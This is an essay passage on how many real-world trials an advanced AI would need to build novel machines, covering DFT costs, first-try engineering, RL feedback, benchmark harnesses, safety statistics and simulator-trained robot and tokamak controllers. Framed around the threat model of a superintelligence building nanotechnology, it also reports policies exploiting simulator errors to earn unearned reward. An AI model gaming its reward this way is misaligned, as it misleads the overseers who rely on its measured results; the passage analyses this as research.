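Describing one electron on a grid with ten points in each direction takes a thousand numbers, and each further electron multiplies the total by a thousand. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them, so describing them takes 10^84 numbers. Most of these are repeats because electrons are interchangeable, but more than 10^54 remain, which is thousands of times the number of atoms in the Earth.

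Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular is density functional theory (DFT), which replaces the full table with the density of electrons at each point in space. Storing the density takes only K³ numbers, however many electrons there are. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density is enough, in principle, to determine a system's lowest energy. But nobody knows the exact formula for calculating the energy from the density, so chemists approximate the part that describes how electrons affect one another.

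The cost of ordinary DFT grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate method called GW grows roughly with the fourth power. Suppose that a calculation with 100 electrons takes a minute with DFT and 100 minutes with GW:

| Electrons | DFT | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

One of Drexler's gears has about 3,500 atoms and on the order of 10,000 electrons that matter for its chemistry. Each calculation covers only one arrangement of the atoms, so simulating the gear for a billionth of a second would take about a million calculations.

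Accuracy is a problem too. A material's band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can help to carry a current, and engineers need to know it to make LEDs and solar cells. Band gaps calculated with the simplest version of DFT are often wrong by a factor of two. GW is much more accurate, but in one set of tests its result for diamond, which has a very simple structure, was still off by 8%. An error like that doesn't matter to a chemist who wants to reject the worst 90% of a thousand candidate materials and make the rest in a laboratory, but it may matter a great deal to someone who needs a complicated machine to work the first time it is built.

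Better computing also can't supply facts that nobody has recorded. The band gap of a particular piece of silicon depends on its impurities, which someone has to measure.

### How far AI has improved the calculations

The table describes today's methods, and future ones may be far faster. Nobody has proved that useful nanomachines are hard to simulate, and a designer could again choose those that are easy. Researchers can sometimes check a faster method without new experiments, by comparing it with a slower method they trust or with published measurements.

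AI is already helping in this way. DeepMind's FermiNet (2020) is a neural network that approximates the full table for small molecules without storing it. In 2025 Microsoft researchers presented Skala, a neural network that estimates the unknown part of DFT. Skala predicts the energy needed to pull small molecules apart into atoms to within about one kilocalorie per mole, which chemists usually consider accurate enough.

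Other systems learn to imitate DFT and run much faster. To build the Open Molecules 2025 dataset, Meta and its partners ran more than 100 million DFT calculations, which took about six billion processor-hours. Neural networks trained on these results can simulate groups of atoms far too large for DFT, but they also learn its errors.

This work weakens the argument from AlphaFold's archive. The training data came from computers, so an AI with enough processors could make more without laboratory experiments. It would still have to know where the calculations go wrong, and for large, moving structures unlike anything in chemistry today, there may be no trusted slower method to check the calculations against. Where there is none, researchers have to go back to experiments.

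### Building from known parts

An experienced engineer can often design a new circuit board that works the first time. She doesn't have to simulate the electrons in every chip, because the manufacturer has tested the chips and published how they behave. Designing a transistor requires detailed physics, but once it works reliably, engineers can treat it as a simple switch and combine billions of them.

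Suppose that a machine has m parts and each behaves as predicted with probability q. If the parts fail independently and all of them have to work, the chance that the machine works at the first attempt is

q^m.

If a machine works only when all 50 of its parts behave as predicted, its chance of working is 95% when each prediction is 99.9% reliable, 61% at 99%, and about 0.5% at 90%. A small improvement in knowledge of the parts can therefore take a machine from almost never working to nearly always working.

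Testing the parts separately helps just as much. Suppose a machine needs five new proteins and each design has a 20% chance of working. Trying one design for each protein would produce a full working set about once in 3,000 attempts. A laboratory could instead test 20 designs for each protein, all 100 at the same time, and would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one working design for every protein. However, parts that work alone may not work together.

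The machines that Drexler imagined have no catalogue of tested parts, and an attempt to start one went badly. The theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle set up the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s. One of the first steps was to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and pull the tool away without taking the atoms with it. Their better tool failed four times out of five in one computer simulation, but succeeded every time in a later, more detailed one.

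An experiment could have shown which simulation was right. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, joined the project to do such experiments, but his group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of the surface. Without clear images, they couldn't have told whether the atoms were in place. They moved to silicon, which is easier to work with. Moriarty had warned in 2004 about practical problems with such tools. He knew about these problems partly because many of his own experiments had failed when a molecule stuck to the tip.

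A superintelligence might have avoided this trouble by choosing silicon at the start or by not using this kind of tool at all. But the theorists had done competent work on the design and still didn't foresee that the microscope would stop them.

### Fewer and faster experiments

*If Anyone Builds It* lists several ways an AI could try to get more out of experiments it can't avoid. It might find the answer in old observations, find a quicker test, or run many rough tests in parallel. It might combine several tests into one and do the extra work of separating the results. Or it could skip a test by building something that works whatever the answer is, as engineers did with a GPS satellite whose clock could run with or without Einstein's correction.

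All of these are sensible, and scientists already use them. But the dispute is over how many rounds of experiments nanotechnology would still need, and the website gives no estimate of that.

It uses Einstein as an example of how much a great mind can deduce. His theory of gravity explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, so careful thinkers had good reason to believe it before anyone photographed the 1919 eclipse to test it. The example shows that old data can settle a question about the laws of nature. But critics of one-shot nanotechnology accept that the relevant laws are known and doubt that anyone can work out what those laws imply for a large and unfamiliar machine. Einstein's success is weaker evidence that this can be done.

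The physical work could also get faster. At present an AI would need skilled people to prepare samples and repair equipment, and Yudkowsky's critics expect this to slow it down for years. More automated laboratories and better robots would weaken that argument, so it may not hold in ten years.

### One ball and one cup

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has run a workshop that tests how well people solve a much easier problem when they have only one try. He and a co-author describe it in *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (2023), a dramatised account based on several true stories. Wentworth will roll a metal ball down a toy car track and off the end, and participants have to say where on the floor to put a cup to catch it. They can measure anything they like and do partial runs, such as stopping the ball at the bottom of the track, but they get only one full run.

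A character called Alison relies on textbook physics. If the ball drops a height h on the track and all its energy goes into forward motion, it leaves at a speed of

v = √(2gh),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. She gets 3.4 metres per second and calculates that the ball will land 0.8 metres away. Then she remembers that a rolling ball also spins, which takes up some of the energy. For a solid ball, the formula becomes √(10gh/7), about 15% slower, which would bring the cup roughly 12 centimetres closer. She corrects for this and still misses. She had noticed that the track bends when someone pokes it, but decided that this couldn't matter much.

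Another character, Robert, films the ball as it reaches the end of the track and works out its speed from the distance it moves between frames. He then uses the standard formula for the flight,

x = v√(2H/g),

where H is the height of the end of the track above the floor. After a last-minute adjustment of half an inch, the ball hits the back of the cup and knocks it over, which counts as a success.

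Measuring works better because the track affects the flight only through the ball's velocity as it leaves the track. Measuring that velocity includes the effects of bending, friction, spin and anything Robert hasn't thought of, so he doesn't need to know which of them matter. Alison has to think of every effect and calculate each one correctly, and Wentworth isn't even sure that bending was the main reason she missed.

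Wentworth puts the success rate in the real workshops at about 5 to 15%, and says that about half of the successes were luck. For example, one person forgot a factor of two and happened to get the right answer. Of the roughly four participants or groups who estimated the speed from video, about half succeeded. One group measured the speed but then averaged it with the speed from their energy calculation, as a compromise between two members, and missed. These are an organiser's recollections of a handful of cases, so the 50% figure is very rough. But the ball lands in nearly the same place each time, so the failures weren't bad luck.

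A later reviewer complained that letting the ball roll to the end of the track felt like cheating, since the rules discourage tests that cover more than about half of the run. Wentworth agreed that the task seemed much harder without that test. The result therefore depends heavily on which partial tests people accept.

These results give some support to both sides of the nanotechnology dispute. Participants could succeed without first missing the cup, so a full failure wasn't necessary. But those who did well usually experimented on the actual track, and they couldn't have learned from a textbook how that piece of plastic would bend.

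### Machines that had to work the first time

In 1945 the United States built two kinds of atomic bomb. Scientists tested the implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, about three weeks before the military used one on Nagasaki. They did not test a complete gun-type bomb before the military dropped one on Hiroshima, killing tens of thousands of people.

The scientists were confident in the gun-type bomb because its design was simpler and they could test its components and measure its materials separately. A full test would also have used up almost all the enriched uranium they had. To get this confidence, they accepted a design that used scarce uranium inefficiently.

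The physicists trusted their calculations for the implosion bomb much less. Before the test, they ran a betting pool on the size of the explosion, with guesses from zero to about twice the actual result. The project had ordered a steel container of about 200 tons to save the plutonium if the test failed, but never used it for that purpose.

Measurements of parts had already prevented one mistake. The scientists had planned a gun-type bomb for plutonium as well, but in 1944 they measured samples from a new reactor and found that the plan wouldn't work. Earlier samples from a different source hadn't revealed the problem.

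The James Webb Space Telescope had to work on its first deployment for a different reason. It operates about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where astronauts can't repair it. When the Hubble telescope turned out to have a flawed mirror, astronauts were able to visit it and install a correction. Webb was also too big to fit in a rocket without being folded, so during its first weeks in space it had to unfold a mirror and a sunshield the size of a tennis court. NASA counted 344 single points of failure, any of which could have ruined the mission.

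NASA and its contractors practised unfolding the James Webb Space Telescope's sunshield on the ground, using equipment to offset gravity, and spent about 100 days testing the mirrors and instruments in a very cold vacuum chamber. They couldn't test the complete telescope unfolded, cold and weightless at the same time. The partial tests did find faults, such as fasteners that came loose from the sunshield's cover during a vibration test in 2018.

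The telescope cost nearly $10 billion, about twice what NASA planned in 2009, and launched more than seven years later than planned. Testing wasn't the only cause, but finding and fixing faults on the ground accounted for some of the delay. Even careful testing doesn't always succeed, and engineers have lost other spacecraft that passed their tests.

The bomb and the telescope both show that people can sometimes build a new machine without a complete prototype failing first. In each case, though, they had years to make the parts, test them and replace the ones that didn't work. An AI that designed a nanomachine might need fewer of these tests, but someone would still have to make the parts before testing them.

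## How much a learner gets from each attempt

When a fastener came loose during testing of the Webb telescope, engineers could see which one it was. In much of today's RL for language models, a program checks only the final answer and returns a pass or a fail, which doesn't show where the model went wrong. The more predictable that result was, the less the model can learn from it.

Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the result supplies on average at most

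−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. Take a task with a 1% success rate. A success would be a surprise worth about 6.6 bits, but it happens only once in a hundred attempts. Each failure supplies less than 0.015 bits, because the learner should have expected it. The average is about 0.08 bits.

| Success rate | Most information per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.002% |
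| 10% | 0.47 bits | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 98% |

The last column matters for methods like DeepSeek's, in which the model learns nothing from a question if all 16 answers earn the same reward. At a success rate of 0.1%, all 16 answers fail on about 98 of every 100 questions, and the computing spent on those questions is wasted.

Long tasks easily end up in the bottom row. A learner that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. If a checker marks each step and stops the attempt at the first mistake, the first step supplies one bit, the second adds half a bit on average (because the learner reaches it half the time), and so on, for a total of nearly two bits. That is about 180 times as much as the final result alone gives, but it requires someone who can tell whether a single step was right.

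### Ord's comparison with text prediction

A language model may write a lot of text before it gets one bit of feedback. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) argues that RL therefore offers a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pre-training for the same amount of computing.

In pre-training, a model learns from every token. At the start, a token can supply at most about 16 bits, which is what it takes to pick one from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Ord estimates that this falls to about 3 bits once the model can guess most of the text. In RL on hard mathematics problems, models were writing more than 10,000 tokens per answer and getting at most one bit from each answer, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. The amount per token falls further as tasks get longer. For software tasks that take a person an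 hour or two, Ord guesses a million tokens per attempt, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token.

Ord's numbers are upper limits, and a model may absorb much less in either kind of training. He adds that developers can sometimes give partial credit, and that a bit about whether a program works is worth more to its user than a bit about the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. His best guess is that RL has worked so well because it produces great skill in a narrow range of tasks. For example, DeepMind had a program that played Go better than any person but couldn't play noughts and crosses.

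*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a reply from July 2026, puts much more weight on the difference in value between the two kinds of information. Most of the information in pre-training text is unrelated to the task at hand, while the RL reward concerns only success at that task. The essay's evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, token by token, works less well than RL, even though it supplies far more information per attempt than a pass or a fail.

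The essay is explicitly speculative. One of its examples is that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, but each step can include many attempts. At DeepSeek's 512 attempts per step, ten steps would be 5,120 attempts.

The essay agrees with Ord's side that RL works only if the model already succeeds at a reasonable rate, because RL can move the model only a short way from where pre-training left it. Developers therefore first train the model on examples that resemble the target task, until it succeeds often enough for RL to work. This is a serious limitation for abilities that need costly trial and error, because there may be no recorded examples of them.

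In a separate argument, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that RL training needs 10,000 times more computing to match the improvement from letting a model use 100 times more computing when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this figure comes from a few points on charts with no numbers on one axis, and that training methods have probably improved since. In one comparison at a smaller scale, a better RL method more than doubled the rate of improvement. This is a good reason to distrust the 10,000 figure, but it doesn't affect the argument about bits.

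### Saving computing or saving trials

All of these comparisons are per unit of computing. That is reasonable for mathematics, where computing is nearly the whole cost of an attempt. It is much less useful for a robot that might break its hand, or for a drug trial, where computing is a negligible part of the cost.

Suppose one method needs 1,000 trials with $1 of computing per trial, while another needs 100 trials with $50 of computing per trial. If computing is the only expense, the first method costs $1,000 and the second $5,000. If each trial also costs $100 in wear and staff time, the first costs $101,000 and the second $15,000. The second method is cheaper when wear and staff time cost more than about $4.44 per trial.

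So a method can be inefficient by Ord's measure and still be what a developer wants for an ability that needs costly trial and error. Pre-training yields far more bits per unit of computing, but that doesn't help if the text doesn't contain the missing knowledge.

### Choosing what to try

A learner can get more from each trial by avoiding trials with predictable results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods that pick problems of medium difficulty, where the success rate is far from both 0% and 100%. DAPO doesn't save trials, because it makes the attempts first and then throws out the groups in which every answer earned the same reward. GRESO uses each problem's history to predict when this will happen and skips the problem before the model attempts it, which would save money if trials were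 expensive.

Choosing problems of medium difficulty doesn't help much when a developer needs the learner to solve very hard ones. A trial is useful when its result is uncertain because the learner lacks knowledge that the result would supply. Watching fair coin tosses doesn't make anyone better at predicting them, even though each toss supplies a full bit of information.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) built a method around this distinction in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. In each trial, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers often use such choices to train a reward model, a network that predicts what people will prefer, and then use its predictions as the reward in RL.

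For each prompt, the Google DeepMind team's language model writes 16 answers. Then 100 small networks each predict, for every possible pair, how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other. The method selects for feedback the pair on which the 100 predictions differ most. It has no reason to select a pair if all the networks agree that either answer is equally likely to be preferred. In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. A choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would teach the model almost nothing, so the method selects "positive" and "Neutral." instead. It updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices, so that the next pairs come from the current language model rather than an earlier version.

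This method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match ordinary "offline" training with 200,000, a more than tenfold reduction. The team projects that a million choices would match offline training with a billion, a 1,000-fold reduction, but this comes from extending fitted curves. The curve for offline training has to be extended to 5,000 times as many choices as the team used.

The measured figure is promising, but a test with real people could easily produce a lower one. In this test, a larger AI model that had learned from real human choices simulated the answers. Offline training was also the weakest of the four methods compared, and some of the saving came from updating the models continually rather than from choosing questions well.

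In this setting, an odd question wastes a few seconds of someone's time. A robot that always picked the action it knew least about would also learn quickly, but it would eventually break something.

### Learning more from the same trial

A failed attempt usually tells the learner more than that it failed. A programmer whose code crashes gets an error message, and can remember which fixes she has already tried. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) try to get a language model to learn from this kind of information.

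Language models can already learn from a record of earlier attempts if it is part of the text they receive. The trouble is that the improvement disappears along with the record. Gou and colleagues therefore move the lessons into the weights:

1. The model attempts a task several times, with the record of its earlier attempts in front of it.
2. A copy of the model, the teacher, receives a condensed version of the whole record. At each point in the old attempts, it writes what it would do now. Nobody carries out these new decisions.
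3. A second copy, the student, learns to make the same decisions without seeing the condensed record.

Only the first step uses real trials. The test used 749 software tasks. The original model solved 5.3% of them, or 76.4% when it could read the record of its attempts. The student solved 51.4% without the record. Training the model only to imitate the recorded attempts raised its score to 8.0%. A standard RL method solved 17.7% and used 9.6 times as many attempts.

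The saving required more computing. Having the teacher go through each attempt 16 times instead of once raised the share of the improvement that the student kept from 32% to 65%, with no new attempts. Over those 16 passes, the teacher wrote nearly three times as much text as the original record contained. The extra computing is well worth it when a laboratory test takes a week.

However, the 51.4% is for tasks the model had practised, and may partly reflect memory of particular solutions. On 494 software tasks it had not practised, its success rate nearly doubled, but only from 4.6% to 8.8%. The comparison with RL also slightly favours the new method, because it counts RL's complete training run even if RL reached its best score earlier.

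Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, trained a small language model by RL on just one problem, calculating how many photons it takes to pull apart a short piece of DNA. Its average score across subjects from mathematics to biology rose from 6.4 to 30.8. Training on a standard set of thousands of mathematics problems raised it only to 19.5.

Training on one problem still took about 287,000 attempts, because the model wrote 16 answers for each of 128 copies of the problem in each of 140 training steps. Li and colleagues needed fewer problems and answer keys, which can help a lot in fields where an expert has to write them, but they didn't show that a model can learn from a handful of tries.

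The model probably also had most of the ability already, and the training got the model to use it. Yu and colleagues mention research in which some models improved at mathematics even when their rewards were spurious. The photon problem may be an accidental example, since its printed answer is 2 but should apparently be 3. By the problem's own figures, two photons supply about 598.5 of the 600 units of energy required.

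### Unfamiliar games

People often need very few tries at something new. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well AI systems do the same. Its small game-like environments have no instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them without training. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who are new to the game. Because the formula squares this ratio, a system that needs ten times as many actions as the human baseline scores only about 1% on that level.

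In March 2026 The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for that model, 62.7% and 99.9%, on environments that ARC Prize keeps unpublished.

The two results come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can carry over from one move to the next. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness keeps notes that the model chooses to write, and Astra scored 62.7% with it. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra scored 99.9% with that one. This suggests that learning from a few tries consists largely of remembering what the earlier ones showed. However, Astra also ran at a different reasoning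 setting in each case, so the harness may not explain the whole difference.

A harness can also contain so much human help that the score is a poor measure of the model's own ability. In an earlier test described by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on an environment the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This objection applies less to Astra's score because the Provider Adapter manages memory in a general way.

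At 99.9%, Astra needed about as few actions as the human baseline, which is strong evidence against the idea that AI systems always need far more trials than people. It did a lot of thinking between actions, at a total cost of about $19,000, and it had already had an enormous amount of pre-training. People also start with prior learning. Someone can pick up an Atari game in minutes because they have already learned to see and act in the world, according to the July essay on RL.

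The games are also forgiving. A wrong move wastes a few actions, and a player who gets stuck can restart the level. A score of 99.9% therefore shows that Astra can learn an unfamiliar system quickly when mistakes are harmless, but not that it would avoid a move that ends the game permanently.

### Proving that a system is safe

A learner that masters a task in ten trials may still need millions to show that it is safe. A pass-or-fail result gives the most information when the learner fails half the time, but a safe system hardly ever fails. If it fails once in a million attempts, each attempt gives at most about 0.00002 bits of information. Ord notes the same problem for developers who want to raise a model's reliability above 99%, because they have to train it on tasks it already does well.

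The 30 million accident-free miles in the earlier driving example come from a general rule. After n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate p that we can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that log(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, gives

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. One failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

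This calculation holds however clever the learner is. It also assumes that the trials resemble the situations the system will meet later.

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a car would need

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years, because a small difference is hard to tell from luck. RAND concluded that test driving alone could not settle the question before the cars went on sale.

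By September 2025, the self-driving car company Waymo's vehicles had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reported roughly 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The comparison is Waymo's own and depends on how well the company estimated the human crash rate, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. If human drivers would have had 30 such crashes and Waymo's cars had three, the probability of that happening by chance would be less than one in a billion.

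Waymo's 127 million miles are too few to show whether its cars reduce deaths. By RAND's figure, average drivers would have had only about 1.4 deaths over that distance, so a car no safer than a person would still have had about a 25% chance of having none. Even with no deaths, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human average. At least two people had died in crashes that involved a Waymo car. In both cases another driver ran into a Waymo that had stopped, but the human average also includes deaths that weren't the driver's fault, so leaving these two out would make the comparison unfair. Counting both raises the upper limit to about 5 deaths per 100 million miles.

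Waymo's record on injuries makes it likely that its cars also kill fewer people. This inference from common accidents to rare ones could be wrong if the cars had an unusual fault that was almost always harmless but occasionally fatal. The company also collected most of this evidence on public roads, with passengers in the cars and other people around them. Developers couldn't build up such a record for a failure that nobody could recover from, such as failing a first critical try. They would have to rely on evidence from more common, survivable errors or on tests that only imitate the real situation.

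## Practising in simulation

Airline pilots practise engine failures in a flight simulator because practising with passengers on board would be too dangerous. AI systems can also practise in simulators, often in thousands of copies at once, and their failures are harmless as long as they can't act outside the simulator. But the practice only helps if the simulator resembles the world in the ways that matter for the task.

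### From the simulator to the real machine

Developers usually go through five steps:

1. They build a simulator, either by writing down the physics or by training a neural network on recordings.
2. They list the properties they are unsure about, such as friction, and vary them at random from one simulated attempt to the next.
3. They use RL to train a policy, the rule that turns what the system observes into an action.
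4. They run the policy on real equipment.
5. They correct the simulator where the real results differ from the simulated ones, and train again.

In domain randomisation, engineers randomly vary the simulator's settings during training. A policy that has practised on slippery, sticky and ordinary floors should cope with a real floor whose friction nobody has measured. The alternative is system identification, in which engineers measure the real equipment and set the simulator to match.

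*ZEST* (2026), which covers athletic movements that a robot might copy from a person, describes varying the ground friction and the masses of the robot's parts, adding noise to its sensors and shoving it at random. According to the paper, too much variation can make a robot overcautious or too aggressive.

*AffordSim* (2026) included a small test of randomisation in which robots had to pick up a banana and put it on a plate. They had learned this task only from simulated examples. Four control systems made ten real attempts each. When the simulated objects had appeared in varied positions, 12 of the 40 attempts succeeded, compared with two when they had always appeared in the same place. Success rose as the range of positions widened to 20 centimetres and then levelled off, even though the widest range came with the most training examples.

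It is hard to know in advance which properties to vary. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), varying the camera position and the height of the table helped most. In *VLK* (2026), varying the lighting raised a walking robot's success rate from 41% to 87%, while varying the camera raised it only to 48%. The *VLK* figures come from tests in a simulator, so they are only indirect evidence about real rooms.

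### Equations and recordings

A simulator built from known physics uses equations to calculate what happens next. This works well for a walking robot, because engineers know the weight of each leg and the strength of each motor. It works less well when the equations take too much computing, as with large molecules, or when nobody can write down the details. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, give as examples a bag of gravel, the tab on a drinks can and a T-shirt that a robot has to fold.

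A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen after an action. Many recent ones produce video. The network receives the last few camera images and the robot's next movement, and generates the images that should follow. Developers don't have to write equations for how a T-shirt moves, but they do need recordings of a robot handling one.

Simulators built from equations leave out effects that the engineers forgot or simplified, but they are often still accurate in situations nobody has tried. World models can learn effects nobody thought of, but their predictions become unreliable when an action leads to a situation unlike those in the recordings. Some simulators combine the two, using equations for the physics people understand and a neural network for the rest.

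### How small errors add up

A simulator can predict each step almost perfectly and still give a badly wrong estimate of a policy's value. The simulation lemma, from 2002, limits how large this error can be. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by g^t, where g is the discount factor. With g = 0.99, a policy that earns the full reward at every step has the maximum value, 1/(1 − g) = 100.

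Total variation measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the world give to any event. If this difference is at most e at every step, and the simulator has the rewards right, then it can misjudge a policy's value by at most

ge/(1 − g)².

One factor of 1/(1 − g) appears because a wrong step can change all the reward that comes afterwards. The other appears because roughly 1/(1 − g) steps count, and each could go wrong. With g = 0.99 and e = 0.001, the error can be as large as 9.9 out of 100. With e = 0.01, the limit is 99 out of 100, which is useless because a policy that looks nearly perfect could still earn almost no reward.

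Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this formula exaggerates large errors, because it keeps adding new mistakes after the simulator has already gone wrong. They proved that the largest possible error is

1/(1 − g) − 1/(1 − g(1 − e)).

This gives about 9.0 for e = 0.001 and 49.7 for e = 0.01. Nobody can lower these figures without further assumptions, since Lobel and Parr also constructed a case that reaches them. In a version of their example, the learner receives a reward of 1 at every step until it falls into a trap, where it gets no reward and can't leave. If the real chance of falling in is 1% per step and the simulator omits the trap, the simulator predicts a value of 100, while the true value is about 50. So the worst case for a simulator is omitting a small, steady risk of an irreversible error.

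A policy trained in the simulator can fall short of the best possible policy by up to twice as much, because the simulator may overestimate the value of the trained policy and underestimate the value of the best one. At e = 0.01, the loss can be almost total.

Most simulators do better than the worst case. Many errors cancel out or make no difference, and a controller that keeps measuring the real machine can correct for a simulator that drifts. Errors also matter only in situations the policy reaches. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that averages the error over the situations the policy reaches in the simulator. For example, a simulated cup can break unrealistically without causing problems if the policy never drops it and the simulator models the grip accurately. However, RL changes which situations the policy reaches, so errors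 that were harmless can start to matter.

### Why training finds the errors

Suppose a developer compares 100 policies in a simulator. Each would succeed half the time in the real world, but the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random amount, typically ten percentage points. The best-looking policy will then appear to succeed about 75% of the time. With 10,000 policies, that figure rises to nearly 90%. Rerunning the simulator doesn't reveal the overestimate, because the error for each policy is the same every time.

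RL does something similar on a larger scale. It adjusts the policy towards whatever earns more simulated reward, whether by doing the task well or by relying on a simulator error that makes the task easier than it really is. Researchers call the second case model exploitation, and it doesn't require any intention to cheat. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) names it as the characteristic failure of training policies inside a world model.

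Amigo's team saw this happen with a humanoid robot that had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. The robot earned reward for two simulated attempts that could not work on a real robot. In one, it moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In the other, the hand stayed at a distance and an invisible force pulled the box towards it.

The recordings can make such errors more likely. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *PlayWorld* that people mostly succeed when they demonstrate a task, so the data for a world model trained on their demonstrations includes few failures. The model's most common mistake was "hallucinated success", such as showing a robot picking up an object that it had missed. When they used RL to improve a policy inside such a model, the policy's real-world success rate fell.

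Some methods partly address this problem. *WoVR* (2026) limits how long errors can build up by starting simulated attempts from selected moments instead of always from the beginning. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a second model to score how likely each imagined video is to be wrong and uses the score in RL, which helps only if the second model can spot the error.

### Controlling a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. Researchers hope to produce electricity with tokamaks by fusing atomic nuclei. The plasma is unstable, so a controller has to adjust the magnets constantly. If the controller loses control, the plasma can collapse within milliseconds, which can seriously damage a large machine.

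In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller for TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, entirely in a simulator. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator, which was built from the physics of plasmas and electrical circuits. The researchers varied the plasma's pressure, its resistance and the distribution of its current, within ranges taken from earlier experiments, and added the delays and noise of the real equipment. Training ran on 5,000 copies of the simulator at once and usually took one to three days.

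They also knew which regions the simulator modelled poorly. They ended simulated attempts that entered those regions and penalised the policy, so it learned to avoid them. They did something similar for a fault in the power supplies, which could get stuck when the current in a coil changed direction.

The controller then ran on TCV without further training, setting the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. In the first test it kept the edge of the plasma within 0.75 centimetres of the target on average, and an error of two centimetres would have been acceptable. It also held two separate plasmas in the machine for a fifth of a second. The researchers couldn't have trained it on recordings of such unusual shapes, because few or none existed, but they could simulate the shapes because the equations still applied.

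This success fits the lemma better than it may seem. With 10,000 steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, rewards more than a few hundredths of a second ahead hardly counted in training, so errors had little time to accumulate. The controller also received new measurements at every step.

Shutting the plasma down is harder to simulate, because many things change quickly and physicists don't understand all of them. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) combined equations with neural networks to simulate a shutdown. For example, a standard formula estimated how long the plasma would hold its heat, and a network could adjust the result by at most 25%. Partly because the equations already described much of the plasma's behaviour, the model needed recordings of only 311 pulses (short runs of the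 machine), just five of which came from the high-performance conditions that the team cared about.

The team used RL in this simulator to plan how to reduce the plasma's current, tried the plan on TCV, and retrained the model on the results. One early plan ended in a collapse because the plasma sat slightly too far from the inner wall, which made it about ten times as unstable. The team then added random errors in this gap to the simulator. When a similar error occurred on the real machine during a later plan, the plasma stayed stable. Some early pulses failed, but the last five all ended safely.

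Two of those five had about 20% more current than any high-performance shutdown in the data. Both worked, one despite losing part of its heating, and the team had made its predictions beforehand, so these successes were not cherry-picked. But a method that works half the time would still succeed in both attempts a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues claim only that the model can handle "small extrapolations".

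Accurate predictions of past pulses don't guarantee good control. In *From Forecasting to Feedback*, Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this by using a physics simulator in place of the real machine and training world models to imitate it. When the training data was narrow, increasing it from 500 to 5,000 recorded runs of the same kind cut the model's error in familiar conditions from 0.345 to 0.135, but raised its error in unfamiliar conditions from 0.96 to 1.06.

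The model with the broadest data had the lowest overall prediction error, but the controller trained in it lasted for only 43% of the run in its worst test. A controller trained in a model with nearly twice the error lasted for at least 94% of the run in every test. Adding random noise to the controllers' actions during training reduced the number of completed tests from 19 out of 24 to five. Shi and colleagues trained only one controller of each type, so luck may explain the ranking. They also did not use a real tokamak.

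### Robots that practise in learned worlds

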